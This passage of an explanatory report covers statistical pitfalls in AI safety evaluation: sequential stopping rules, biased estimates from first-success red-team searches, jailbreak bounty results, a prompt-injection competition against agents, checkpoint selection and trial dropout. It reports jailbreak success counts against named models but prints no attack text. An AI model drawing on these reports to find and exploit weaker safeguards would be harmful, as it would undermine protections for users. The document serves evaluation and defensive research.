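The confidence interval also needs adjusting. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, describe repeated confidence intervals, whose stated coverage holds across all the planned looks together. With five looks under Pocock's rule, the team calculates an ordinary 98.4 percent interval and can report it as a 95 percent repeated confidence interval. In the safety training example, this widens the interval from 1.6–6.4 points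 to about 1.1–6.9. The wider interval remains valid if the team stops at any planned look for any reason, including one it hadn't thought of beforehand.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM (2026) applied this approach to AI benchmarks. They reanalysed the answers of 206 vision-language models, which respond to questions about images, on a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. They used a Pocock spending function and added questions in batches of 100. Narrowing the interval to 2.5 points either side of the score took 20 percent of the questions, 2 points took about 30 percent, and 1.5 points took about half. The remaining questions added very little precision, because the benchmark gives six datasets equal weight and the smallest ones account for most of the uncertainty.

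Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. For pairs more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60 percent of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76 percent of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55 percent. That comparison favors the sequential test, which could use up to 14,400 questions, the full benchmark. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size test is more efficient per question. They did not correct for comparing so many pairs, so the 5 percent error rate applies to each comparison separately.

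### A look after every prompt

An anytime-valid test lets a team check results after every prompt, stop when it likes, or extend a study it had meant to end, without planning the number of looks or the total number of prompts in advance. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, called an e-process, which starts at 1 and cannot grow on average if the hypothesis is true. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, explain this as gambling. A player bets against the hypothesis at every observation. No bet is favourable if the hypothesis is true, so a player who gets rich has good reason to doubt it.

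Suppose a team hopes that a model fails on about 5 percent of harmful prompts, and wants to reject the hypothesis that it fails on 10 percent or more. After each prompt, the team multiplies the evidence by the probability of that outcome at a 5 percent failure rate, divided by its probability at a 10 percent rate. This factor is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, for a pass and 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, for a failure. The team rejects the hypothesis when the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted error rate of 0.05.

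If the model never fails, the number of passes required is

ln 20 / ln(0.95/0.90) = 2.996 / 0.0541 ≈ 55.4,

so the team needs 56 straight passes. Each failure halves the evidence, and making up for it takes ln 2 / 0.0541 ≈ 12.8 passes, or about 13 more. A team that sees five failures along the way needs 120 passes.

The average multiplier shows why this procedure is safe. If the true failure rate is p, it equals

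(1 − p) × 0.95/0.90 + p × 0.5.

When p is 0.10, this comes to 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. When p is higher, it is below 1; for example, it is 0.989 when p is 0.12. The same holds at every prompt, regardless of earlier results, so the evidence after any number of prompts is at most 1 on average.

Choosing when to stop can't raise the average evidence above 1, just as a gambler in a fair game can't come out ahead on average by choosing when to leave. Let q be the probability that the evidence reaches 20 within some number of prompts, and suppose the team stops when it does. The final evidence is at least 20 with probability q and is never negative, so its average is at least 20q. Since the average is at most 1, q is at most 1/20. This bound is the same for any number of prompts, so it also covers a study with no limit. The result is called Ville's inequality and was proved in 1939.

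Being able to check the results at any time can require more prompts. A team that commits to a fixed number of prompts can reject the same hypothesis after 29 passes and no failures, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. When the true failure rate is 5 percent, though, the e-process needs about 180 prompts on average, roughly as many as a fixed test with an 80 percent chance of rejecting the hypothesis. The e-process also eventually rejects it in every case.

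This bet works badly when the safeguard's true failure rate is only slightly below 10 percent. The logarithm of the evidence rises on average only if the true rate is below about 7.2 percent. At 8 or 9 percent the evidence tends to shrink, and the team may test forever without rejecting the hypothesis, even though it is false. One remedy is to run several bets of different sizes and average the results, as Zhou and colleagues do. The average still starts at 1, and its expected value doesn't grow if the hypothesis is true.

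The problem is more serious when the prompts aren't independent. Suppose they come in groups of ten paraphrases, and the model passes or fails each group as a whole. A passing group multiplies the evidence by 1.056¹⁰, about 1.72, and a failing group reduces it almost to nothing. With a true failure rate of 10 percent, the average multiplier per group is about 0.9 × 1.72, or 1.55, when it should be no more than 1. The first six groups all pass in 53 percent of such studies, which is enough for the test to reject and make the model look safer than it is.

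Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found false positives of this kind in simulations with dependent turns of dialogue. They also found them when one model was better on some questions and worse on others, but the two were almost equal overall. They therefore treat a dialogue, or if necessary a complete run of the benchmark, as a single observation. They warn that using different random seeds doesn't make runs independent if the runs share a cache or something else on the provider's side.

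To limit the cost of human labels, Zhou and colleagues use a language model as judge and ask people to label only some of the answers. Their method decides whether an update improved a model, worsened it or made no important difference. In their experiments, following the usual advice to label answers where the judge is unsure required more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent. This happens because the method divides each correction by the chance of choosing that prompt. If people rarely check the answers that the judge is confident about, a single error among them would cause a huge loss, so every bet has to be tiny. Their design therefore makes the chance of checking each prompt at least proportional to how wrong the judge could be about it.

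An e-process can also provide an interval. The team runs one for every candidate value of the failure rate and keeps the values for which the evidence against them hasn't reached 20. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct such intervals, which hold simultaneously at every point in the study. They also tried using earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, but choosing at random sometimes did better.

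### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A team that is estimating a failure rate and isn't testing a hypothesis can stop when the interval around its estimate is narrow enough. If the spread of a measurement is known, the interval's width depends only on the sample size, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on the result and doesn't bias it.

Failure rates are harder to handle because the interval's width also depends on the rate. The ordinary formula requires about 1,540 prompts for an interval of 2.5 percentage points either side at a failure rate of 50 percent, 550 at 10 percent and 60 at 1 percent. A team that happens to see few failures early therefore stops sooner and underestimates the harm. A model that fails on 2 percent of prompts has a 30 percent chance of passing 60 in a row, and the ordinary formula then gives an interval of zero width around zero.

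The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a precision-based tool. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how the tool fits a Bayesian model as answers come in and, by default, stops when the 97 percent interval is narrower than a chosen width. Optstop can stop repeating a single question or end the whole evaluation. A fallback rule ends the evaluation if the interval has practically stopped narrowing.

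Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, covering three types of score at low, middle and high performance. In each setting, a model answered about 200 questions ten times each. Every run continued through all of the roughly 2,000 trials, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped. With a target width of 5 points, stopping early would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the score from the full run by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. When Pilditch pooled the settings, the average effect of stopping was between −0.002 and 0.003, so there was no sign of a consistent bias.

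These results cover models' performance on mathematics, exam questions and writing. A safety team would usually compare two arms, and the default interval is rather wide for that. If each arm has an interval of 2.5 points either side at the 97 percent level, the difference between them has an interval of about 3.2 points either side at the 95 percent level. An effect of 4 points would only just be distinguishable from zero.

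The tool optstop has a safeguard for rare failures, which matter most for safety. When the estimated score is below 1 percent, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so it keeps sampling longer. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score among them was about 5 percent.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on synthetic data, with the trigger at 10 percent instead of 1. In the hardest case, the success rate in the data was 0.65 percent. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 percent, about four times the actual rate. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent. The overestimate probably comes from the tool's starting assumptions, which place about 95 percent of their weight on rates between 5 and 95 percent. The ordinary formula tends to err in the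 opposite direction, making a rare harm look rarer than it is.

The test shows that the safeguard works once it is active, but the default setting may not activate it in time. An estimate of 2.7 percent is above the 1 percent trigger, so if the tool uses that estimate to decide, it could still stop after 120 trials. The safeguard also applies only to low scores, so it covers rare harms when an evaluation scores a harmful answer as 1, but not when it scores a safe answer as 1, because the same harms then appear as scores near 100 percent. The tool also sets a minimum success probability of about 0.25 percent for every question, which makes it unsuitable for much rarer failures.

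Narrow intervals can also miss the true value. In simulations with a fixed number of questions and no early stopping, the tool's 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch therefore presents the target width as a guarantee of precision, and does not claim that the intervals contain the true value 94 percent of the time.

### Valid tests and biased estimates

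A stopping rule can control false positives perfectly and still leave the estimated effect biased, as the STOPIT-2 review suggested. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations and ten looks at the data under Pocock's rule. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in the trials that reached significance, about 50% above the true value, and 0.23 in the others. The average across all trials was 0.45.

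The e-process has the same weakness. In the worked example, the evidence can reach 20 only if the observed failure rate is below 7.2 percent at that moment. Every team that rejects the hypothesis therefore reports a rate below 7.2 percent, including the few that reject it when the true rate is 9 percent.

Asikanius and colleagues say the bias of the ordinary estimate is relatively small in most cases when averaged over all the ways a study could have gone, but can be substantial when a study stops early for benefit. They cite work by Freidlin and Korn, who found that stopping early has a negligible effect on the estimate if a trial has a good monitoring plan and collects at least half its data first. In the simulation above, the overall average was nearly 30 percent too high, probably because the first look came after only 30 patients.

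Corrections exist, but each has a drawback. *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* (Grayling and Wason, 2022) compares nine estimates for a trial with one interim look. The best-known unbiased estimate is correct on average over all trials, but it is often badly biased when trials that stop early and trials that continue are considered separately. In a trial that stops at the first look, it is identical to the ordinary estimate and so corrects nothing. Its overall average is correct because it adjusts the estimates from trials that continue.

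Other methods correct the estimated effect for early stopping. Asikanius and colleagues don't recommend them as a default because, they report, these methods reduce the bias without removing it, make the estimate less precise, and can even make a treatment look harmful when the trial stopped because the treatment was working. There is no agreed method, and most trials report the uncorrected figure. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, would prefer researchers to choose in advance a less biased way to estimate the effect.

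Early stopping can also distort the results for other outcomes. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial in premature babies that stopped halfway because vitamin E reduced bleeding in the brain. The trial missed an increase in sepsis that later research found. A team that stops testing a safeguard as soon as harmful answers fall could similarly miss a rise in refusals of innocent requests. AI developers can easily get an unbiased estimate by running the same two models on a fixed number of new prompts after stopping and reporting only those results.

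### Whether Bayesian analysis is immune

Pilditch justifies optstop partly by the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for stopping makes no difference to a Bayesian conclusion. This principle follows from the likelihood principle, which Anscombe defended. In the e-process example, suppose a team starts with even odds between failure rates of 5 and 10 percent. When the evidence reaches 20, the odds in favour of 5 percent are 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. That probability is correct whether the team planned the number of prompts or stopped because it liked the result.

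Critics judge a Bayesian stopping rule by how often it declares success when the intervention does nothing. With a flat prior, a 97.5 percent probability of benefit is equivalent to an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero. A team that checks ten times and stops if it reaches that threshold will wrongly announce a benefit nearly 10 percent of the time, just as it would with ordinary p-values. A sceptical prior makes early mistakes rarer, but with unlimited checks a useless intervention will still eventually reach the threshold. Bayesians reply that this calculation assumes the true effect is zero, which nobody knows in practice, and that when they report a 97.5 percent probability of benefit, the benefit will be real 97.5 percent of the time if the prior is right.

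That condition matters a lot. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 safeguards, of which 10 cut the failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent and 990 have no effect. With no limit on prompts, all 10 effective safeguards eventually reach evidence of 20, and so do up to about 50 of the others. A team that started from even odds would be 95 percent sure that each of these 60 works, although only about one in six does. A team that started from the true odds of 1 to 99 would end at odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of 17 percent, which matches the share that work. Ville's inequality holds in both cases, since no more than 5 percent of the useless safeguards reach 20.

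The principle therefore protects a team that fixes a good prior in advance. Pilditch acknowledges that it does not cover part of optstop, because the prior for each question depends on the answers so far, but argues that this prior's influence fades quickly and that the more important decisions, about when to end an evaluation, use a fixed prior.

Regulators also have a practical reason to ask for error rates. Asikanius and colleagues, several of whom work for medicines agencies, point out that agencies need to judge all trials by the same criteria, but that terms like statistical significance have no obvious Bayesian equivalent. A developer who prefers a Bayesian rule can still estimate its false positive rate by simulating trials of a safeguard that has no effect and counting how often the rule wrongly indicates success.

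## Ending a red-team search and choosing a training checkpoint

The stopping rules above assume that a team counts every attempt and tests both arms the same way. Red teamers often look for a way past a safeguard and stop when they find one, or after going long enough without finding one. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The limits they found included time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, fixed numbers of queries, and stopping once the results settled. Developers face a related choice when they pick one of the many versions of a model that training produces.

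### Stopping at the first success

Suppose every attempt to break a model has the same independent chance p of success, and a tester stops at the first success, on attempt N. The obvious estimate of p is 1/N. The first success comes on attempt n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, so the average estimate is

E[1/N] = Σ (1/n)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p = p/(1 − p) × Σ (1 − p)ⁿ/n = −p ln(p)/(1 − p).

The last step uses the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, which equals −ln(1 − x), with x = 1 − p.

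If the true rate is 10 percent, the average estimate is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9, or about 26 percent. Quick successes cause most of the excess. One tester in ten succeeds on the first attempt and reports a rate of 100 percent, and another 9 percent succeed on the second and report 50 percent. Long searches can't offset these overestimates, because no estimate can fall below zero. The exaggeration is proportionally larger for rare failures. The average estimate is 4.7 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and about 0.7 percent when the true rate is 0.1 percent.

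If a team stops testing the undefended model at the first successful attack but gives the defended one a fixed number of attempts, a useless defence that leaves the true success rate at 10 percent will seem to cut it from 26 to 10 percent on average. If the team does the reverse, the same defence will seem to make the model much easier to break. Stopping at the first success in both arms makes a working defence look weaker than it is. A defence that halves the true rate from 10 to 5 percent would show average rates of 26 and 16 percent, a reduction of only 38 percent.

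Pooling attempts across testers removes nearly all of the bias from stopping at the first success, much as pooling does for studies that stop early. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and 100 testers each stop at their first success, they will make about 1,000 attempts in total, so the pooled success rate will be about 10 percent.

A single team can reduce the bias by continuing until it has k successes. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling, and *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) credits Haldane with the first discussion of it, in 1945. Dividing k by the number of attempts still gives too high a rate, and *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the bias may be considerable when k is small. For a true rate of 10 percent, the averages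 are:

| Successes before stopping | Average of k/N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% |
| 2 | 16.5% |
| 5 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 11.0% |

If a red team stops at its kth success, on attempt N, the unbiased estimate of the success rate p is (k − 1)/(N − 1), for k of two or more. The formula leaves out the last attempt because stopping there guarantees that it is a success. The probability that the kth success comes on attempt n is C(n − 1, k − 1)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n − 1, k − 1) counts the ways to place the earlier successes. Multiplying by (k − 1)/(n − 1) turns that count into C(n − 2, k − 2), which leaves p times the probability that success number k − 1 comes on attempt n − 1. Those probabilities sum to 1 over all n, so the average estimate is exactly p.

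A team that gets its fifth success on attempt 41 should therefore report 4/40, or 10 percent, not 5/41. With only one success, the formula gives zero or is undefined, so a tester who stops at the first success can't use it. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes work on a variant, (k − 1)/N, which slightly underestimates the rate. At a true rate of 10 percent, the variant averages 8.3 percent when testing stops at two successes and 9.7 percent when it stops at five.

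Testers can also inflate a rate by choosing which attempts to count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in material that the agents read. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions. The success rate was 3.2 percent per chat and 12.8 percent per submission, so comparing one system's rate per chat with another's rate per submission could show a fourfold difference between two equally vulnerable systems.

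Some teams report how long it took to succeed instead of a success rate. A speaker from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times from single searches are very noisy. If the chance of success per minute is constant, the times for two equally strong safeguards will differ by a factor of three or more half the time, and by a factor of thirty or more about 6 percent of the time. FAR.AI's thirtyfold gap is therefore probably real, but a gap of 5 hours against 2 would be very little evidence of a difference.

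### Stopping after a quiet spell

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can still put an upper limit on the success rate. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and Kaur traces the bound behind it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Three hundred attempts without a success rule out rates above about 1 percent, and about 3,000 such attempts rule out rates above 0.1 percent.

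The rule assumes that the testers chose n in advance. Suppose they instead continue until they see 100 failures in a row, then report a limit of 3 percent. If the true rate is 4 percent, they will reach that run after about 1,460 attempts on average, including about 58 successes. The full record would give the correct rate, but the last 100 attempts make the model look safer than it is. Developers who patch the model after each success can reasonably ignore the earlier attempts, because those attempts tested a different system. They can avoid the bias by running a fixed number of new attempts after the final patch.

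Paraphrased attempts also raise the limit. If 300 attempts are 30 ideas worded ten ways each, the limit can be as high as 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Several days without a full jailbreak can make a system look more robust than it is, as happened in a public exercise described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited people to jailbreak a version of Claude guarded by input and output classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that works across the target questions.

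If Anthropic had stopped after the first five days, which had no successes, it would have reported that nobody cleared the challenge. It avoided this by setting the end date in advance. If the four successes had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7 percent. The chance of success therefore probably rose during the week. Participants had time to learn, an automatic grader gave them quick feedback, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on February 5. The rule of three can't account for such changes, even with an accurate count of chats.

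The count of people may also be incomplete. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the total leaves out anyone who tried it and never passed.

Anthropic had previously run a two-month bounty on a prototype. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 405 people were invited, 183 took part and nobody found a universal jailbreak. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If every hour had an equal and independent chance of success, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, or one per 1,080 hours at the low end of the estimate. Finding no jailbreak would not support any limit without a record of hours or attempts.

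Recording effort also makes it possible to compare systems that received different amounts of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older system and one in about 198,000 attempts, over 1,736 hours, on the newest, a 73 percent lower rate. But if the newest system were as vulnerable as the older one, testers would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because testers found so few vulnerabilities.

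Cunningham and colleagues also report that the newest system had the longest minimum time to a discovery, 30 hours. This measure favours systems with few discoveries, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than the only discovery on another system, even when the two systems are equally hard to break.

Another system in the same paper used a low-compute classifier to decide what a stronger one should check. Participants in the bounty programme sent this system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A limit calculated from the bounty applies to attempts like those the participants made, and better-equipped attackers may do much better.

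Jailbreaks chosen by experts can succeed far more often than ones drawn at random. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four models. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one domain. No combination was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the universal share of combinations drawn this way. Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks (6 percent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 (2 percent). When experts chose 500 combinations, Grok 4.5 had 385 (77 percent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 231 (46 percent).

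The two stronger models also withstood the experts' combinations, which gives a separate limit of 0.6 percent for that kind of search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm and colleagues, reports a lower bound of about $14,000 on the cost of finding a jailbreak with their toolkit. They excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and they state that the result does not certify safety.

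A period without a jailbreak is harder to interpret when a bounty is open-ended. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that a bounty for universal jailbreaks would become an ongoing private programme, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Six months without a jailbreak in such a programme could mean that the safeguards are strong or that few people are trying. A running count of participants, hours and attempts would help outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

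### Choosing the safest checkpoint

In machine learning, "early stopping" means testing a model periodically during training on data kept out of training, and stopping when its score no longer improves, because more training would mostly fit quirks of the training data. Unlike stopping a trial early, which changes the data behind an estimate, this changes the model itself, often for the better. The bias arises when developers use safety scores to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and then report the same scores as evidence that it is safe.

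Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints that all comply with 10 percent of harmful prompts, and tests each on a separate set of 200. The standard error of each score is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the best checkpoint appears to comply with about 6 percent of prompts. If the untrained model scores 10 percent and the team reports its best checkpoint, it will report a 40 percent reduction even though training had no effect. A cautious team that reports its worst checkpoint would report about 14 percent.

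More candidates make the problem worse. Arviv and colleagues note that modern training often produces hundreds or thousands of candidate models. In this example, the best of 1,000 would score just under 4 percent. Testing 20 checkpoints on 2,000 prompts each would bring the best score back up to about 8.7 percent.

In practice, some checkpoints are safer than others, so choosing the best-scoring one is usually sensible. If the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as the standard error, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average. The winner would score about 4.4 percent but have a true rate of about 7.2 percent. The team would have picked a better model, but the rate it reported would be about 2.8 points too low.

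Teams usually give all checkpoints the same prompts, which reduces the bias from selection. An easy set of prompts lowers all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help one checkpoint beat another. If the correlation between the checkpoints' errors is 0.75, only a quarter of the error variance can affect the ranking. This halves the typical gap between the best score and the truth, so the best checkpoint appears to be at 8 percent instead of 6. All the scores may still be too low because the prompts are easy, and running the same prompts again won't reveal this. Testing the untrained model on them as well removes much of this shared error from the difference between the arms.

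The selection bias disappears if the team tests the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts. Luck on the first set influenced the choice but is unrelated to luck on the second, so the new score is correct on average. In the example with equal checkpoints, it would average 10 percent. Testing the winner on 200 new prompts adds only 200 answers to the 4,000 used to choose it. If the team dislikes the new score and picks another checkpoint, the second set has become part of the selection, and the team needs another fresh set to get an unbiased score.

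In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to choose prompts. They used half of a model's responses to identify the tenth of jailbreak prompts that worked best on it, then measured those prompts' success on the other half. New responses to the same prompts were enough for their purpose, but a developer who makes a claim about harmful requests in general needs new prompts.

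The prompts also have to be new to the model. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that the developers of a small Turkish language model had added training examples that used the exact questions from one of their tests. This raised the score but made the test less meaningful. The developers discovered the problem only by reading the transcripts, where one answer matched the training text word for word.

Another remedy is to fix the checkpoint before looking at safety scores. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, reports its main comparison at training step 300 and labels its longer runs separately. A fixed step prevents researchers from selecting a checkpoint by its score, provided that they didn't choose the step because its results looked good.

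If a team picks the best of several training runs, a fresh test set can't correct its claim about the training method. Runs of the same method differ because of the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data. In the most extreme case, one small Llama model complied with between 73 and 82 percent of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Five identical models tested on separate sets of 440 prompts would typically span about 4.6 points by chance. These models all answered the same 440 prompts, so at least part of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the runs.

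Chang and colleagues measured this variation on a larger scale, using models trained on 25 data mixtures with three pretraining runs for each. They gave every model the same safety training with two seeds. A single model's average compliance with jailbreak prompts was typically 3.4 points away from the average for its data mixture. This is about as large as the variation among the mixtures, and comparing two mixtures using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23 percent of the time. If a developer trained 20 such models and released the best, it would be roughly 6 points safer than the method's average. A fresh test would confirm the score, because that model really is safer, but the next model trained the same way probably wouldn't match it. These models had only 1 billion parameters, so the variation may differ in larger ones.

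The released ufakzeka-1 model failed 38 times on a test of its identity. Three models trained with the next recipe, each using a different seed, failed 46, 30 and 59 times. Reporting only the best seed would suggest that the new recipe cut failures by 21 percent, but the average was 45, which is 18 percent more than the released model's total. The developers now train three seeds per round. In Chang and colleagues' data, averaging three pretraining runs reduced the typical error from 3.4 points to 2.0, which is still too large to detect a small safety improvement reliably.

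## People who drop out of trials

When researchers test a safeguard on people, some participants leave before the study ends. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in things nobody measured, but only if the analysis includes everyone who was assigned. Those who remain may differ between groups because the safeguard may have influenced who stayed. Researchers call this differential dropout, whether the groups lose different numbers of people or the same number for different reasons.

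### Equal numbers, unequal reasons

Suppose a company tests a safeguard that interrupts distressing chats with advice to seek help. It assigns 1,000 users to each arm. In each arm, 200 users are vulnerable and have a 30 percent chance of coming to harm, while the other 800 have a 5 percent chance. The safeguard doesn't change these chances, so if no one dropped out, about 100 people in each arm would come to harm.

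Suppose 100 vulnerable users leave the safeguard arm because the interruptions annoy them, and 100 less vulnerable users leave the control arm out of boredom. Each arm loses 10 percent of its users, leaving 900. Of those, 70 (7.8 percent) come to harm in the safeguard arm and 95 (10.6 percent) in the control arm, so the useless safeguard seems to cut harm by 26 percent. If the vulnerable users had left the control arm and the less vulnerable users had left the safeguard arm, the safeguard would have seemed to raise harm by 36 percent.

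Unequal losses can also leave the comparison unbiased. If 300 people leave one arm and 100 leave the other for reasons unrelated to their risk, both rates stay at 10 percent on average, and the study only loses precision. If vulnerable users leave both arms at the same rate, the comparison is fair but describes a less vulnerable group. A safeguard that mainly helps vulnerable people would then look less useful than it is.

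Researchers usually check whether the arms lost similar numbers of participants and whether those who left differed at the start from those who stayed. These checks are worth doing, but Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* that no statistical test can establish whether dropout depends on the missing outcomes. They suggest comparing how widely outcomes vary in each arm. If a treatment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, the spread should be equal, so a difference among the remaining participants suggests selective dropout. But a treatment that helps some people more than others would also change the spread and could cause a false alarm.

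Selective dropout probably affected *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants. The 51 people missing at the one-month follow-up had started with an average depression score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed, and significantly more of them came from the chatbot arm. The researchers didn't ask why people left. If the chatbot arm lost more of its depressed participants, those who remained would look healthier at follow-up even if the chatbot did nothing. Adjusting for the starting scores would remove some of this bias, but not the part caused by people leaving because of how they felt during the trial.

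### Counting everyone, or only those who followed the plan

An intention-to-treat analysis compares all participants in the arms they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. It estimates the effect of giving people an intervention, which is usually what a developer needs to know before launching a safeguard, since some real users will also ignore it or switch it off. A per-protocol analysis includes only the participants who followed the study plan closely enough. It is meant to estimate how well the intervention works when people use it as intended, but its arms are no longer the ones randomisation created.

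*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, recommends intention-to-treat as the usual main analysis. It also warns that many analyses described as intention-to-treat leave some participants out. Filling in missing outcomes with estimates keeps everyone in the analysis but prevents bias only under strong assumptions about the people who left.

The best-known warning about per-protocol analysis comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs. Patients who reliably took their placebo had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than patients who didn't. The placebo can't have caused this, so the reliable patients must have differed in their health or habits. Adjusting for such differences in a 1980 analysis didn't remove the gap, and some researchers concluded that they should trust only intention-to-treat analyses.

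That conclusion was probably too strong. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* describes a 2016 reanalysis that also adjusted for changes in the patients' condition during the trial. The gap fell to 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Adjustment can therefore work if researchers record the right things about participants throughout a study. A short online trial of a chatbot will usually have much less data to adjust with.

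Intention-to-treat analysis can hide a benefit among people who use an intervention properly. In the same project, 20.0 percent of patients assigned to the drug clofibrate died within five years, compared with 20.9 percent of those assigned to placebo. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of patients in each arm took less than 80 percent of their medication. If clofibrate did nothing for that third, the overall reduction of 0.9 percentage points corresponds to about 1.4 points among the rest (0.9 divided by two thirds). This calculation rescales the randomised comparison, so it doesn't assume that people who took their pills were otherwise like people who didn't.

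Excluding patients from the analysis has often made new treatments look better, though usually only slightly. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a review of 133 cancer trials. Of these, 69 percent had left some randomised patients out of their original analyses, often more from the new treatment arm. The reviewers put about 1,800 patients back into the analyses. For chemotherapy in soft tissue sarcoma, the estimated reduction in the death rate then shrank from 15 percent (p = 0.06) to 10 percent (p = 0.16).

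The amount of dropout does not reliably indicate how biased a trial's result is. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports one study in which trials with a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, which excludes some participants according to a rule, had odds ratios about 20 percent more favourable than trials that counted everyone. Another study found no such exaggeration in trials that lost more than 20 percent of their participants.

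### The Active Site laboratory trial

The research organisation Active Site used both kinds of analysis in a trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and trained all of them for four hours in using language models. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

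Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without guidance. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each one came from. The primary outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

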